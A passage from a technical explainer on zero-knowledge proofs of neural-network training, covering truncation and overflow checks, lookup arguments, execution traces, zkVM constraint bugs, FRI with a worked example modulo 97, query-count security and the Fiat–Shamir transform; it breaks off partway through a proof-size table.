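This still leaves 16 solutions, one for each allowed remainder, because every field element is exactly divisible by 16. With $r=0$, the solution is $q=4088$, because 16 times 4088 is 65,408, which leaves 8071 when divided by 8191, and 8071 represents −120. The new weight would then be $8-4088=-4080$, which represents −255. Melissaris and colleagues therefore also check the range of the quotient. If $q$ must lie between −255 and 255, then $16q+r$ lies between −4080 and 4095. That interval contains fewer than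 8,191 integers, so no two pairs $(q, r)$ can give the same field element, and only the correct solution remains.

Omitting the remainder doesn't work either. *Towards Practical Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Simple Models*, by Farooqi, Ghazi and Anwar, describes a small prototype that rescales products with the equation $zS=xy$, where $S$ is the scale. Here that equation becomes $16z=-120$. The honest value −8 doesn't satisfy it, and the only field element that does is 4088.

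### Overflow

Range checks on a truncation cannot detect that the product had already wrapped around the modulus. For example, if a weight of 8 is multiplied by an input of 3 at a scale of 16, the stored integers are 128 and 48, and their product is 6144. This is more than half of the modulus, 8191, so it represents −2047, which truncates to −128 with a remainder of 1. Both values pass their range checks, so the verifier accepts $8\times3=-8$.

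To prevent this, the equations must also bound the factors. If neither factor can exceed 63 in absolute value, the product is at most 3969 in absolute value and cannot wrap around. Larger primes leave more room, but neural networks sum many products. If numbers of up to $2^8$ are stored at scale $2^{16}$, each product can reach $2^{48}$. Modulo $2^{61}-1$, a sum of 2,048 such products cannot wrap around, but a sum of 4,096 might.

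Akgül and colleagues also use range proofs to exclude overflow, and Melissaris and colleagues check the range of every intermediate value the prover commits to. Garg and colleagues choose a field large enough for the biggest number they expect in training, plus a security margin. Training without proving takes 11.5 seconds in their 128-bit field, up from about 1 second, because ordinary processors have no instructions for numbers of that size.

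### ReLU and its sign bit

Neural networks also use functions that are not made of additions and multiplications. The most common is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Checking ReLU requires the sign of its input, which field arithmetic does not provide.

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, obtain the sign from a bit decomposition in which the top bit counts as negative. With six bits, −20 is $-32+8+4$. Its top bit $s$ is 1, while the top bit of 12 is 0. The output of ReLU for an input $z$ is then

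$$\text{ReLU}(z)=(1-s)\,z.$$

The backward pass, which computes the gradient, multiplies the incoming gradient by the same factor $(1-s)$, so the prover can reuse the bit $s$. Sun and colleagues decompose each product into bits before truncating it, so the same bits also give the quotient and remainder.

Bit decomposition has its own wrap-around problem. Modulo 8191, thirteen one bits represent 8191, which equals 0, so a prover who may use all 13 bits can present zero as a number with sign bit 1. Melissaris and colleagues found this dangerous for decision trees, where a flipped sign can make an inferior split appear best. They add a value $v$ that must be 1 if $z$ is nonzero and 0 otherwise, and require $(1-v)s=0$. This check adds two committed values and three multiplications.

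### Lookup tables for exponentials and square roots

For smoother functions, both sides can agree on a table of inputs and outputs. A *lookup argument* proves that every pair the prover used appears in it. A few rows of a table for $e^x$ at scale 16, rounded to the nearest integer, look like this:

| Input $x$ | Stored input | $e^x$ | Stored output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 16 |
| −0.25 | −4 | 0.779 | 12 |
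| −0.5 | −8 | 0.607 | 10 |
| −1 | −16 | 0.368 | 6 |
| −2 | −32 | 0.135 | 2 |

The prover doesn't have to search the table inside the proof. A technique that Melissaris and colleagues adapt for their own protocol turns the question into an equation between fractions. Suppose the prover looked up the values 10, 16 and 10. It declares that it used 10 twice and 16 once, and the verifier checks

$$\frac1{X+10}+\frac1{X+16}+\frac1{X+10}=\frac2{X+10}+\frac1{X+16}$$

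at a random point $X$, chosen after the prover has committed to its values and counts. The fractions on the right may only use table entries. If the prover had used 11, which is not in the table, the term $1/(X+11)$ would have no counterpart, and the two sides would differ at almost every $X$. To look up pairs, the verifier first merges each input and output into one number with another random coefficient.

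*Softmax*, which turns a model's scores into probabilities, combines several of these tools. It takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all of them. Take two scores, 0.5 and 1. Subtracting the larger from both doesn't change the result and keeps the table small, so the inputs are −0.5 and 0, and the table gives 10 and 16. Dividing these by their sum, 26, would give zero in both cases. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues avoid this by multiplying by the scale once more before the division:

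$$160=26\times6+4,\qquad 256=26\times9+22.$$

The probabilities are 6/16 and 9/16, or 0.375 and 0.5625, compared with true values of about 0.378 and 0.622. The subtraction requires proving which score is larger. For the maximum $c$ of two numbers $a$ and $b$, the equation $(c-a)(c-b)=0$ shows that $c$ is one of them, and range checks on $c-a$ and $c-b$ show that $c$ is not the smaller one.

Square roots appear in normalisation layers and in optimisers that scale each update by the size of recent gradients. Liang and colleagues use lookup tables for inverse square roots, and Akgül and colleagues store a limited number of points and check a straight line between them. A plain square root doesn't need a table, because it is easier to check than to compute. At scale 16, 2 is stored as 32 and its root as 22, which can be checked by confirming that $22^2\le16\times32<23^2$.

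*Certified but Private* (2026) uses the same lookup argument for non-linear functions and for range proofs, where the table lists the allowed values. Large ranges would need very large tables, so ezkl, a program that translates trained networks into equations, splits numbers into digits from 0 to 16,383 and looks up each digit.

Designers can also replace a function with a simpler one. The sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, is about 0.73 at an input of 1. Garg and colleagues replace it with three straight-line pieces, which give 1 at that input, while Melissaris and colleagues use a version that gives 0.75. Either choice can produce a useful model, but the customer has to accept it beforehand, because the proof covers the simplified function rather than the sigmoid.

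### The execution trace

A long run repeats the same equations, so it is convenient to arrange the values in a table called the *execution trace*. Here each row holds one training step. The columns $a$, $g$ and $u$ contain the prediction, slope and update, each followed by the remainder from its truncation:

| Row | $w$ | $x$ | $y$ | $a$ | $r_1$ | $g$ | $r_2$ | $u$ | $r_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
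| 0 | 8 | 24 | 32 | 12 | 0 | −30 | 0 | −8 | 8 |
| 1 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 24 | 0 | −12 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 19 | 24 | 32 | 28 | 8 | −6 | 0 | −2 | 8 |
| 3 | 21 | 24 | 32 | 31 | 8 | −2 | 8 | −1 | 8 |

Within each row, three equations must hold:

$$wx=16a+r_1,\qquad (a-y)x=16g+r_2,\qquad 4g=16u+r_3.$$

A *transition constraint* links each row to the next:

$$w_{\text{next}}=w-u.$$

*Boundary constraints* fix the values of particular cells. In this three-step run, $w$ must be 8 in row 0, the agreed starting weight, and 21 in row 3, the weight the operator delivers. Further constraints require the values in columns $x$ and $y$ to come from the committed dataset.

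A table with equations that apply to every row is called an *algebraic intermediate representation* (AIR). The equations stay the same whether the run has three steps or 3,000, and only the table gets longer. According to Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, the computation needed to prove a table grows with the number of rows (which their system rounds up to a power of two), the number of columns, the highest degree of the equations and the number of lookup tables.

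The other common format, the *rank-1 constraint system* (R1CS), has no rows. It is a list of equations in which one weighted sum of variables times another equals a third. The first training step becomes

$$(w_0)(x_0)=16a_0+r_{1,0}$$
$$(a_0-y_0)(x_0)=16g_0+r_{2,0}$$
$$(1)(4g_0)=16u_0+r_{3,0}$$
$$(1)(w_0-u_0)=w_1$$

The second step needs four more equations with new variables, as does each later step. R1CS therefore suits irregular computations, where each part needs its own equations, and AIR suits repetitive ones. Farooqi and colleagues note that additions need no extra equations in their R1CS system, while one ReLU needs equations in proportion to the number of bits, perhaps 32 or 64. Range checks also add many equations. The step above contains only two multiplications of variables, but checking its three remainders bit by bit adds 12 more.

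Some machine-learning tools, including ezkl, use a mixed format called PLONKish (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits*). PLONKish uses a table, as an AIR does, but switches can turn each equation on or off in each row.

### A dedicated circuit or a virtual machine

The equations above form a *circuit* for one particular algorithm. A dedicated circuit can be efficient because the designer includes only what the algorithm needs and can exploit its structure. But a different optimiser or loss function requires new equations, which can introduce mistakes. In Farooqi and colleagues' prototype, even a different batch size requires a new proving key.

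A *zero-knowledge virtual machine* (zkVM) replaces these circuits with one set of equations for a simulated processor. The operator writes the training program in an ordinary language such as Rust and compiles it into machine instructions. The zkVM then proves that the processor executed them correctly. Ray and El Jazmi used a zkVM for their private linear regression.

*Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs* (Takahashi, Jana and Yang, 2026) describes a simplified machine with three tables. The program table lists the instructions, and the processor table records what happened in each cycle. Transition constraints make the clock advance by 1 and the program counter by 4, which moves it to the next instruction. The addition table contains triples that satisfy $a+b=c$. Lookups require each executed instruction to appear in the program table and each addition the processor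 performs to appear in the addition table.

The developers write these equations once, and everyone who uses the machine benefits from each audit. The customer can also read the training program as ordinary source code. But the prover has to do more work than with a dedicated circuit. The circuit checks $wx=16a+r_1$ once, while the simulated processor loads two numbers, multiplies them, shifts the result and stores it, and the proof covers every instruction. The customer also has to trust the compiler, because the proof is about the machine code, not the source code. And if the training program itself has an overflow bug, the zkVM will still produce a valid proof of the faulty run.

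### When a constraint is missing

Omitting one equation can make either design insecure. In the dedicated circuit, leaving out the range check on $r_3$ would let the operator deliver any weight. Takahashi and colleagues give an example of a zkVM program that adds 3 and 1, in which a missing constraint allows both 4 and 7 to satisfy the equations. An operator could use such a flaw to change the result of a weight update and still produce a proof that the customer's verifier accepts.

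Ordinary testing tends to miss these errors, because honest runs satisfy the remaining equations and their proofs verify as usual. Takahashi and colleagues instead count the traces that satisfy the constraints for a fixed program and input. There should be exactly one, apart from harmless differences such as empty rows. If there are none, the machine rejects honest runs, and if there are several, a prover can cheat. Their tool found 11 previously unknown flaws in five zkVMs. By the time of publication, developers had confirmed six of the flaws and fixed three. In *Arguzz*, Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis (2025) also report finding 11 bugs, in three of the six zkVMs they tested. One of these, a bug in the widely used RISC Zero that earlier audits had missed, earned a $50,000 bounty.

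Attempts to speed up proving can introduce the same kind of error. Xue and colleagues found that up to 48.7% of the constraints in circuits for neural-network inference were redundant checks, and removing them cut proving time by a third on average. But some checks are redundant only while another check remains. If $x+y=10$ and both numbers must lie between 0 and 10, either range check can be removed because the equation and the other check imply it. If both are removed, $x=-5$ and $y=15$ also satisfy the equation. Xue and colleagues therefore remove checks one at a time and confirm each time that the remaining constraints still imply the removed one.

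Another way to find missing constraints is to act as a dishonest prover. The tool in *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) changes values in an honest trace and checks whether the equations still hold, a check that takes microseconds. If they do, it generates a full proof from the altered trace and reports a flaw only if the zkVM's own verifier accepts the proof. The tool missed 12 known bugs that involved several parts of the machine at once, which changes to single values could not expose.

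## How an interactive oracle proof checks a long computation

An operator could send the customer the whole execution trace, and the customer's program could test the equations on every row, but it would have to read every value the training produced. Opening a few rows at random is quicker but is very unlikely to catch a single false row. If one row in a 10-million-row trace is false, a customer who opens 100 rows finds it with a probability of 1 in 100,000. One false row may be enough for the operator to cheat, because the operator can change a weight in a single update and compute everything afterwards correctly from the changed value, so every other row will pass.

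The operator commits to an encoded version of the trace, so that changing one row of the trace alters most positions in the encoding.

### Encoding a column as a polynomial

A column with four rows determines exactly one polynomial of degree below 4 that takes the column's values at four given points. The operator evaluates this polynomial at 16 other points and commits to the results. If one of the original values changes, the polynomial changes too. Two different polynomials of degree below 4 agree at no more than three points, so the old and new lists of results differ in at least 13 of the 16 positions. Comparing them at one random position would therefore reveal the change at least 81% of the time.

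Such lists form a *Reed–Solomon code*. For a set $S$ of points in a finite field and a *rate* $\rho$, the code contains every list of values that a polynomial of degree below $\rho|S|$ takes on $S$. Here $\rho$ is 4/16, or 1/4. A lower rate spreads errors more widely, but the operator must compute and hash more values for the same trace.

But the customer has no correct list to compare with, and a dishonest operator might not send a codeword. It could encode an honest trace and alter a few positions, or send 16 arbitrary numbers. The customer must establish from a handful of positions that the list is close to some codeword and that this codeword encodes a trace that satisfies the equations.

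### The interactive oracle proof

The usual framework for such checks is the *interactive oracle proof* (IOP), which Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and Spooner introduced in their 2016 paper *Interactive Oracle Proofs*. In each round of an IOP, the verifier sends a message, which the prover reads in full. The prover replies with a long message, the *oracle*, and the verifier may look up single positions in it during that round or any later one. After the last round, the verifier accepts or rejects. The main measures of an IOP's efficiency are the total length of the prover's messages, the number of positions the verifier reads and the number of rounds.

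The IOP model combines two older ones. In an *interactive proof*, which dates from the 1980s, the two sides also exchange messages over several rounds, but the verifier reads every message in full. In a *probabilistically checkable proof* (PCP), the prover writes one long proof, and the verifier reads a few random positions of it. A PCP is thus an IOP with a single round. Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum independently developed the same model under a different name.

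In theory, PCPs already do what the hospital wants. Babai and colleagues wrote in 1991 that with such a proof "a single reliable PC can monitor the operation of a herd of supercomputers". But according to *Scalable Zero Knowledge with no Trusted Setup*, nobody turned the early constructions into working code, mostly because proving took far too long. Proving is slow partly because the prover must prepare for every question the verifier might ask. Many constructions support a main proof with a long series of sub-proofs, each showing that some part of it is sound, and those sub-proofs need sub-proofs of their own. The prover must write them all, although the verifier looks at only a few. In an IOP, the prover first fixes the main proof, the verifier then picks sub-proofs at random, and the prover writes only those.

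In practice, the prover can't give the verifier an oracle, so it hashes each long message into a Merkle tree, sends the root, and later opens the positions the verifier asks for. A *STARK* is an argument built this way from an IOP in which the prover's work grows only slightly faster than the length of the computation, the verifier's work grows with the logarithm of that length, and the verifier sends only random numbers. The verifier's messages don't depend on anything it has read, so it can leave all its lookups to the end.

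### A four-row trace and its 16 values

A very small training run shows the whole procedure. Take a model with one weight $w$ that should reach the value 8, with the loss $\tfrac12(w-8)^2$ and a learning rate of 1/2. Each step moves the weight half of the remaining distance, so starting from 0 it goes to 4, 6 and 7. These numbers need no rounding, which means the example can do without truncation and range checks. Every step must satisfy

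$$2w_{\text{next}}=w+8.$$

The field is arithmetic modulo 97. The operator assigns each row a point, and it chooses the powers of 22, because $22^4=1$ modulo 97:

| Row | Point | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 22 | 4 |
| 2 | 96 | 6 |
| 3 | 75 | 7 |

Multiplying a point by 22 gives the point of the next row, and this makes it possible to write "the next weight" as a formula. The polynomial of degree below 4 that takes these four values is

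$$P(X)=77+15X+23X^2+79X^3.$$

At $X=1$, for example, the coefficients add up to 194, which is twice 97 and so equals 0, the starting weight.

The operator now evaluates $P$ on a larger set of points. It starts at 2 and multiplies by 8 each time, which gives 16 points before the sequence repeats:

| Point | 2 | 16 | 31 | 54 | 44 | 61 | 3 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $P$ | 55 | 86 | 22 | 43 | 30 | 33 | 37 | 78 |

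| Point | 95 | 81 | 66 | 43 | 53 | 36 | 94 | 73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $P$ | 89 | 10 | 9 | 96 | 37 | 82 | 46 | 91 |

None of the 16 points belongs to a row of the trace. Since $8^4=22$ modulo 97, moving four places along the list multiplies a point by 22. So for every point $x$ in the list, $22x$ is also in the list (for example, 2 and 44). The operator commits to the 16 values by sending their Merkle root.

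### Turning the equations into a division

To check the rule for all the steps at once, put the polynomial into the equation:

$$C(X)=2P(22X)-P(X)-8.$$

At the point of row 0 this is $2\times4-0-8=0$, at row 1 it is $2\times6-4-8=0$, and at row 2 it is $2\times7-6-8=0$. It need not be zero at row 3, which has no successor. A polynomial that is zero at a point $a$ is divisible by $X-a$. All three steps are therefore correct exactly when $C$ is divisible by the *vanishing polynomial*

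$$V(X)=(X-1)(X-22)(X-96).$$

Here $C(X)=69+63X+28X^2+34X^3$, and dividing by $V$ gives the constant 34 with no remainder. Rules that multiply columns together produce a $C$ of higher degree, so the quotient also has a higher degree.

The same method checks the starting and final weights. $P$ takes the value 0 at row 0 only if $P(X)/(X-1)$ is a polynomial, and the value 7 at row 3 only if $(P(X)-7)/(X-75)$ is a polynomial. The quotients are $79X^2+5X+20$ and $79X^2+31X+12$.

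The customer can evaluate the vanishing polynomial quickly even when millions of rows give it millions of factors. The powers of 22 are exactly the zeros of $X^4-1$, so $V(X)=(X^4-1)/(X-75)$. For $T$ rows, where $T$ is a power of two, the numerator becomes $X^T-1$, and evaluating it at a point takes $\log_2T$ squarings, or 24 for a trace of about 17 million rows.

Now suppose the operator wants to deliver a weight of 9 instead of 7. It writes 0, 4, 6, 9 into the trace and interpolates as before. The start and end quotients are still polynomials, since the operator openly claims 9 as the result. But at row 2 the rule gives $2\times9-6-8=4$ instead of 0, and the division leaves a remainder. On the 16 points, the supposed quotient takes the values

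$$\text{constant}+\frac{76}{x+1}.$$

One false step has made this quotient differ from every polynomial of degree below 4 in at least 12 of the 16 positions. If such a polynomial $q$ matches the quotient at a point $x$, then $(q(x)-c)(x+1)=76$, where $c$ is the constant in the quotient. This equation has degree at most 4, so it has at most four solutions. The customer still has to detect that the list of values does not come from a low-degree polynomial.

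### Combining the checks at random

There are now four functions to test: $P$ itself and the three quotients. Real systems have hundreds. Testing each one separately would be expensive, so the verifier sends a random number $\alpha$ and both sides use it to merge the functions into one. With $\alpha=10$, the coefficients are 1, 10, $10^2=3$ and $10^3=30$ modulo 97:

$$F=P+10\cdot\frac{C}{V}+3\cdot\frac{P}{X-1}+30\cdot\frac{P-7}{X-75}=61+87X+11X^2+79X^3.$$

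If one of the functions being combined is far from every low-degree polynomial, the combination is too, except for a few values of $\alpha$. The operator must commit to the trace before it learns $\alpha$, or it could choose errors that cancel.

The merging also saves the prover a lot of work. According to the STARK paper by Ben-Sasson and colleagues, the prover's largest polynomial in older systems had a degree of about $T\cdot a\cdot d+T\cdot s$, for a trace with $T$ rows and $a$ columns and $s$ equations of degree up to $d$. Encoding each column separately and combining the equations at random reduces this to $T\cdot d$. The simulated processor in the paper's tests had 94 columns and equations of degree 12, so the degree fell from more than $1{,}128\,T$ to $12\,T$.

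### Folding the polynomial down to a constant

The protocol that tests whether $F$ has low degree is *FRI*, which Ben-Sasson, Bentov and colleagues (2017), in *Fast Reed-Solomon Interactive Oracle Proofs of Proximity*, modelled on the fast Fourier transform. It separates the even powers from the odd ones:

$$F(X)=(61+11X^2)+X\,(87+79X^2).$$

The verifier sends a random number $\beta$. The operator puts $\beta$ in place of the single $X$ in front of the second bracket and writes $Y$ for $X^2$. With $\beta=5$,

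$$F_1(Y)=(61+11Y)+5\,(87+79Y)=11+18Y.$$

The degree bound has halved, from 4 to 2. So has the number of points, because each $x$ has the same square as $-x$ (2 and 95, for example, both give 4). The operator commits to the eight values of $F_1$, and the verifier sends a second random number, say 7. The next fold gives $11+7\times18=137$, which is 40 modulo 97. This is a constant, so the operator sends it openly. A polynomial of degree below a million would need 20 such folds.

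A customer can check each fold without knowing any polynomial. The new value at $x^2$ depends only on the old values at $x$ and $-x$:

$$F_1(x^2)=\frac{F(x)+F(-x)}{2}+\beta\,\frac{F(x)-F(-x)}{2x}.$$

Geometrically, this draws the line through two points of the old list and reads off its height at $\beta$.

### One query from start to finish

Once the operator has sent its commitments and the constant, the verifier picks a random point, say $x=2$. It then makes the following checks:

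1. It opens the trace list at 2 and 44, and at 95 and 53, and confirms the Merkle paths. The values are 55, 30, 89 and 37.
2. It computes the quotient for the rule itself. At 2 this is $(2\times30-55-8)/V(2)=-3/37$, which is 34 modulo 97. The other two quotients at 2 are 55 and 2, so $F(2)=55+10\times34+3\times55+30\times2=620$, or 38. The same calculation at 95 gives 75.
3. It folds 38 and 75 with $\beta=5$ and gets 83. It opens the operator's second list at $Y=4$ and compares.
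4. It opens the second list at $Y=93$, the negative of 4, and finds 36. Folding 83 and 36 with 7 gives 40, which must equal the constant.

The operator never sends a list for $F$. The verifier can compute any position of $F$ from the trace list, which ties the folding to the committed trace.

If the operator wants to deliver 9, the extra term $76/(x+1)$ remains after folding. With the same challenges, two folds turn it into $27/(1-z)$, which has a different value at each of the four remaining points $z$. The operator can send only one constant, which is correct at no more than one of them. If the operator folds as prescribed, one random query exposes it with probability at least 3/4. It could also be lucky with the challenges, because the term disappears if the first is 1 or the second is 96. Modulo 97, this is a real risk of about 2%, which is one reason practical systems draw their random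 numbers from huge fields.

Bruestle and Gafni (2023), in *RISC Zero zkVM*, describe a deployed version, the virtual machine that Ray and El Jazmi used for their private regression. It computes modulo the prime $2^{31}-2^{27}+1$ but draws its challenges from an extension of that field with about $2^{124}$ elements. Each fold combines 16 values into one, rather than two into one. Folding stops at degree 256, when the operator sends the remaining polynomial, so a trace of $2^{24}$ rows needs four folds. The verifier also picks a random point outside all the lists and asks for the polynomials' values there. It computes the quotient at that point and compares it with the operator's figure, and FRI then confirms that the figures belong to the committed polynomials. RISC Zero's *STARK by Hand* works through a numerical example in 12 lessons.

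The four-row example is not zero-knowledge, because every opened value reveals something about the weights. To hide the weights, the operator uses a polynomial of slightly higher degree, chosen at random from those that match the trace at every row. The values at the few positions the verifier opens then look random.

### How many queries are enough

A cheating operator can escape in two ways. It may be lucky with the verifier's random numbers, or all the queries may land where its lists happen to be consistent. The main theorem of the FRI paper by Ben-Sasson and colleagues bounds the total for a list of $N$ values, a field of size $|\mathbb F|$ and $\ell$ queries:

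$$\varepsilon\le\frac{3N}{|\mathbb F|}+(1-\delta)^{\ell}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the fraction of positions in which the list differs from the nearest codeword, capped at a limit that depends on the rate. A large field makes the first term tiny, so the second term determines the number of queries.

No protocol design can guarantee that a single query catches cheating. A cheating operator can always take a fraction $\rho$ of the positions, find a polynomial of the permitted degree that passes through them, and continue as if that polynomial were the real one. In the example, it can match any four of the 16 positions. A query to one of the matching positions finds nothing wrong, so each query misses the cheating with probability at least about $\rho$.

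Suppose that this simple attack is also the best one. At rate 1/2, each query then catches a cheat half the time, and 100 queries give a soundness error of $2^{-100}$, or "100 bits of security". At rate 1/4, a query is worth two bits and 50 are enough. In general, $\lambda$ bits at rate $2^{-R}$ take

$$\ell=\frac{\lambda}{R}$$

queries. The length of the training run does not appear in this formula.

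But the supposition is a conjecture, and what researchers have proved is weaker. For 100 bits at rate 1/8, the number of queries depends on which result the designer relies on:

| Basis for the calculation | Chance that one query catches a distant list | Queries for 100 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Original FRI theorem (2017) | 16% | 408 |
| Later proof, up to distance $1-\sqrt[3]{\rho}$ | 50% | 100 |
| Proof up to the Johnson radius, $1-\sqrt\rho$ | 65% | 67 |
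| Conjecture, up to distance $1-\rho$ | 87.5% | 34 |

Because of the second line, Ben-Sasson and colleagues could say that if their conjectures failed, proofs and checking times would grow at most threefold and the prover's work would barely change. The third line depends on *proximity gaps*, which Goyal and Guruswami describe in *Optimal Proximity Gaps for Subspace-Design Codes and (Random) Reed-Solomon Codes*. In a structured collection of lists, such as all the mixtures of two given lists, either every list is close to the code or most are far from it. As long as this holds, random mixing and folding are safe because they rarely turn a list that is far from the code into one that is close. Proximity gaps have been proved for Reed–Solomon codes up to the Johnson radius.

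In late 2025, Crites and Stewart (2025), in *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures*, disproved several widely used versions of the conjecture in the last line, which had extended proximity gaps all the way to distance $1-\rho$. Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck (2026), in *Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity*, then gave a simple counterexample for codes on multiplicative subgroups of prime fields, the same kind of point set as the powers of 22. The counterexample is at a distance just below $1-\rho$, by a margin that shrinks as the lists get longer, and Crites and Stewart propose slightly weaker conjectures that could still be true. These results don't provide a way to forge proofs, but designers can no longer cite the old conjectures to justify counting $R$ bits per query.

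Practice has only partly caught up. According to the documentation of Plonky3, a toolkit for building proof systems, developers should no longer calculate security by multiplying the number of queries by $R$ and need a proven bound for their settings. The default configuration in docs.rs' *FriConfig*, a reference page for a software library, rose from 84 to 94 queries in response to a result by Gruen and Diamond. Succinct's *Security Model* states that the company's zkVM SP1 Turbo relies on proximity-gap conjectures for its number of queries, while the company's Hypercube system does not. RISC Zero aims for 96 bits of security with 50 queries at rate 1/4, relying on what its *Cryptographic Security Model* calls the "Toy Problem Conjecture". If each query is credited only with the security that the Johnson radius supports, the 50 queries provide about 50 bits.

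### Ten million steps and 23 queries

We can use this calculation to judge Ray and El Jazmi's figure of 23 queries for 10 million steps. Their figure is about the base-2 logarithm of the step count, but the length of a computation does not determine how many queries a verifier needs.

The RISC Zero source code on docs.rs sets the number of queries at 50 for all traces from 8,192 to about 16.8 million cycles. With 23 queries at rate 1/4, the soundness error would be $2^{-46}$ if the conjecture held and about $2^{-23}$, or one in 8 million, by the Johnson-radius count. An error of $2^{-23}$ is poor protection against an operator that can retry many times.

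Perhaps Ray and El Jazmi meant the number of single values the verifier reads, which does grow with the logarithm, but 23 is too low for that as well. In the FRI paper's main theorem, the verifier reads $2\log_2N$ values in a single pass through all the folds. A trace of 10 million rows, padded to $2^{24}$ and encoded at rate 1/4, has $N=2^{26}$ positions, so the verifier reads up to 52 values in one pass, which detects cheating only some of the time. For a soundness error of $2^{-\lambda}$, the STARK paper gives a total that grows as $\lambda\log T$. With $\lambda=100$ and 10 million steps, that product is above 2,300 before any constant factor.

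The depth of the structure under each query grows with the logarithm of the computation's length. If the run grows from 10 million steps to 20 million, a protocol that halves the polynomial with each fold needs one more fold, and each Merkle path gets one hash longer, but the verifier still makes 50 queries. Ray and El Jazmi are right on the broader point that verification time grows very slowly with the length of the computation.

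### The work on each side

The operator first runs the training and fills in the trace. Then it interpolates every column, evaluates the polynomials on the larger set of points, hashes the results and folds. Interpolation and evaluation take the most arithmetic, on the order of $T\log T$ operations per column with fast Fourier transforms. Folding takes much less, with fewer than $6N$ operations in total. Large polynomials are still slow to process. Xia and colleagues cite a measurement of 463 seconds on a high-end server processor to commit to a single polynomial with $2^{28}$ coefficients and prove its value.

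The verifier needs at most $21\log_2N$ field operations for one pass through the folds. For $N=2^{26}$ that is 546, compared with roughly 400 million for the prover's folding. The verifier spends more time on hashing than on these operations. In Ben-Sasson and colleagues' system, Merkle paths accounted for the largest share of both proof size and verification time, so they placed the values of each row under one branch of the tree, and did the same for each set of values that fold together. Their verifier took less than 0.1 seconds for a computation equivalent to 34 billion multiplication gates.

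These figures depend on narrow rows. Each query opens an entire row, and if each training step were one row, a model with a million weights would fill a million columns. The strongest theorem in the STARK paper, with about $T\log T$ work for the prover and $\log T$ for the verifier, applies only to programs that need very little memory, which excludes training. The alternative is to give each elementary operation its own row and prove separately that every value read from memory is the value last written there. This keeps the rows narrow, but the prover's bound rises to about $T\log^2T$, and $T$ now counts single operations. The hospital's 3,000 updates of a million weights need at least three billion rows. The verifier's work barely increases, since the base-2 logarithm of three billion is about 32.

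The verifier must read some things in full, however few positions it opens elsewhere. They include the Merkle roots, the constant or short polynomial that remains after the last fold, and the public statement, which contains the agreed starting values and the commitments to data and weights. The verifier must also read the program or its equations. This takes little time when the program is a short loop that runs 3,000 times, because the same equations cover every pass, but much longer when the program is a circuit that lists every multiplication separately. Aurora, a related proof system that also uses FRI, accepts such circuits, and its verifier takes about a second for a million gates and proportionally longer for larger circuits.

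## From an interactive protocol to a single message, and what its security rests on

In the protocol described so far, the customer's program sends random numbers and the operator answers, so both machines must be online at the same time. The operator can instead compute the random numbers itself with a hash function, in a way that gives it almost no control over them. Cryptographers call this the *Fiat–Shamir transform*. Together with Merkle trees, it turns an interactive oracle proof into a single file. Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and Spooner gave this construction in the paper that introduced interactive oracle proofs.

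### Replacing the verifier with a hash function

The four-row run with the weights 0, 4, 6 and 7 is enough to show the procedure. The operator keeps a transcript, a record of everything it would have sent, and hashes it whenever it needs a random number:

1. It starts the transcript with the public statement: the update rule, the field, the starting weight 0 and the final weight 7.
2. It builds a Merkle tree over the 16 values of the trace polynomial and appends the root.
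3. It hashes the transcript and reads off $\alpha$, which merges the four functions into one, and $\beta$, which it uses for the first fold.
4. It folds, builds a tree over the eight new values, appends that root and hashes again to get the number for the second fold.
5. It appends the constant 40. The next hash gives the point to query, say $x=2$.
6. It opens the trace list at 2, 44, 95 and 53 and the folded list at 4 and 93, with a Merkle path for each.

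The file contains two roots, the constant, six values and 22 hashes from the paths. The customer's program rebuilds the transcript, recomputes each hash and makes the same checks as before. With 32-byte hashes, the file is about 770 bytes, far larger than the four weights it is used to check, so the method is only worthwhile for long computations.

The operator must fix the first root before $\alpha$ exists. If the operator later changes one value of the trace, the root changes, and so do $\alpha$ and every number after it. To prove that this is secure, cryptographers treat the hash function as a *random oracle*, an imaginary function that anyone can query and that returns a fresh random output for each new input and the same output when an input is repeated.

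### Cheating by trial and error

With no customer at the other end, the operator can fail in private. It changes a salt, gets a new root and new challenges, and tries again until a false run happens to pass. A soundness error of $2^{-40}$ is good protection against somebody who has one attempt. An operator alone with a hash function needs about $2^{40}$ attempts, or a trillion, which is feasible for a data centre. Single-file proofs therefore usually aim for 100 to 128 bits. A cheating operator that computes $Q$ hashes succeeds with a probability of roughly

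$$Q\,\varepsilon+\frac{Q^2}{2^{256}},$$

where the second term is the chance of finding two inputs with the same 256-bit hash. With $\varepsilon=2^{-100}$ and $Q=2^{60}$, the first term is $2^{-40}$ and the second is negligible.

Here $\varepsilon$ has to be the error of a single round, not of the whole protocol. Suppose a protocol has 40 rounds and a cheating operator passes each with probability 1/2. Against a live customer, the operator passes all of them with probability $2^{-40}$. Without a live customer, it can retry the first round until it passes, keep that result and move on to the second. This takes two tries per round on average, or 80 in total. Designers therefore prove *round-by-round soundness*, which means that no single round is easy to pass by luck. FRI can meet this requirement because it makes all its queries together at the end and draws the challenge for each fold from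 a huge field.

Designers can also make each retry take more computation. Before it learns the query positions, the operator must find a number that makes the hash of the transcript begin with, for example, 20 zero bits. An honest operator computes about a million extra hashes once, while a dishonest one must repeat this work for each new set of positions it tries. This adds 20 bits to the security of the queries.

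### How long the file is

The length depends mostly on the number of queries and the length of the Merkle paths. Take a trace of $2^{24}$ rows and 200 columns, encoded at rate 1/4, with settings like RISC Zero's: 50 queries, and folds that combine 16 values into one. The operator also commits to the merged polynomial, so that each query needs only one row of the trace, and it stores the 16 values that fold together under one leaf. With 4-byte trace values, 16-byte folded values and 32-byte hashes, one query needs:

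| Committed list | Hashes in the path | Bytes for the path | Bytes for the values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | 26 | 832 | 800 |
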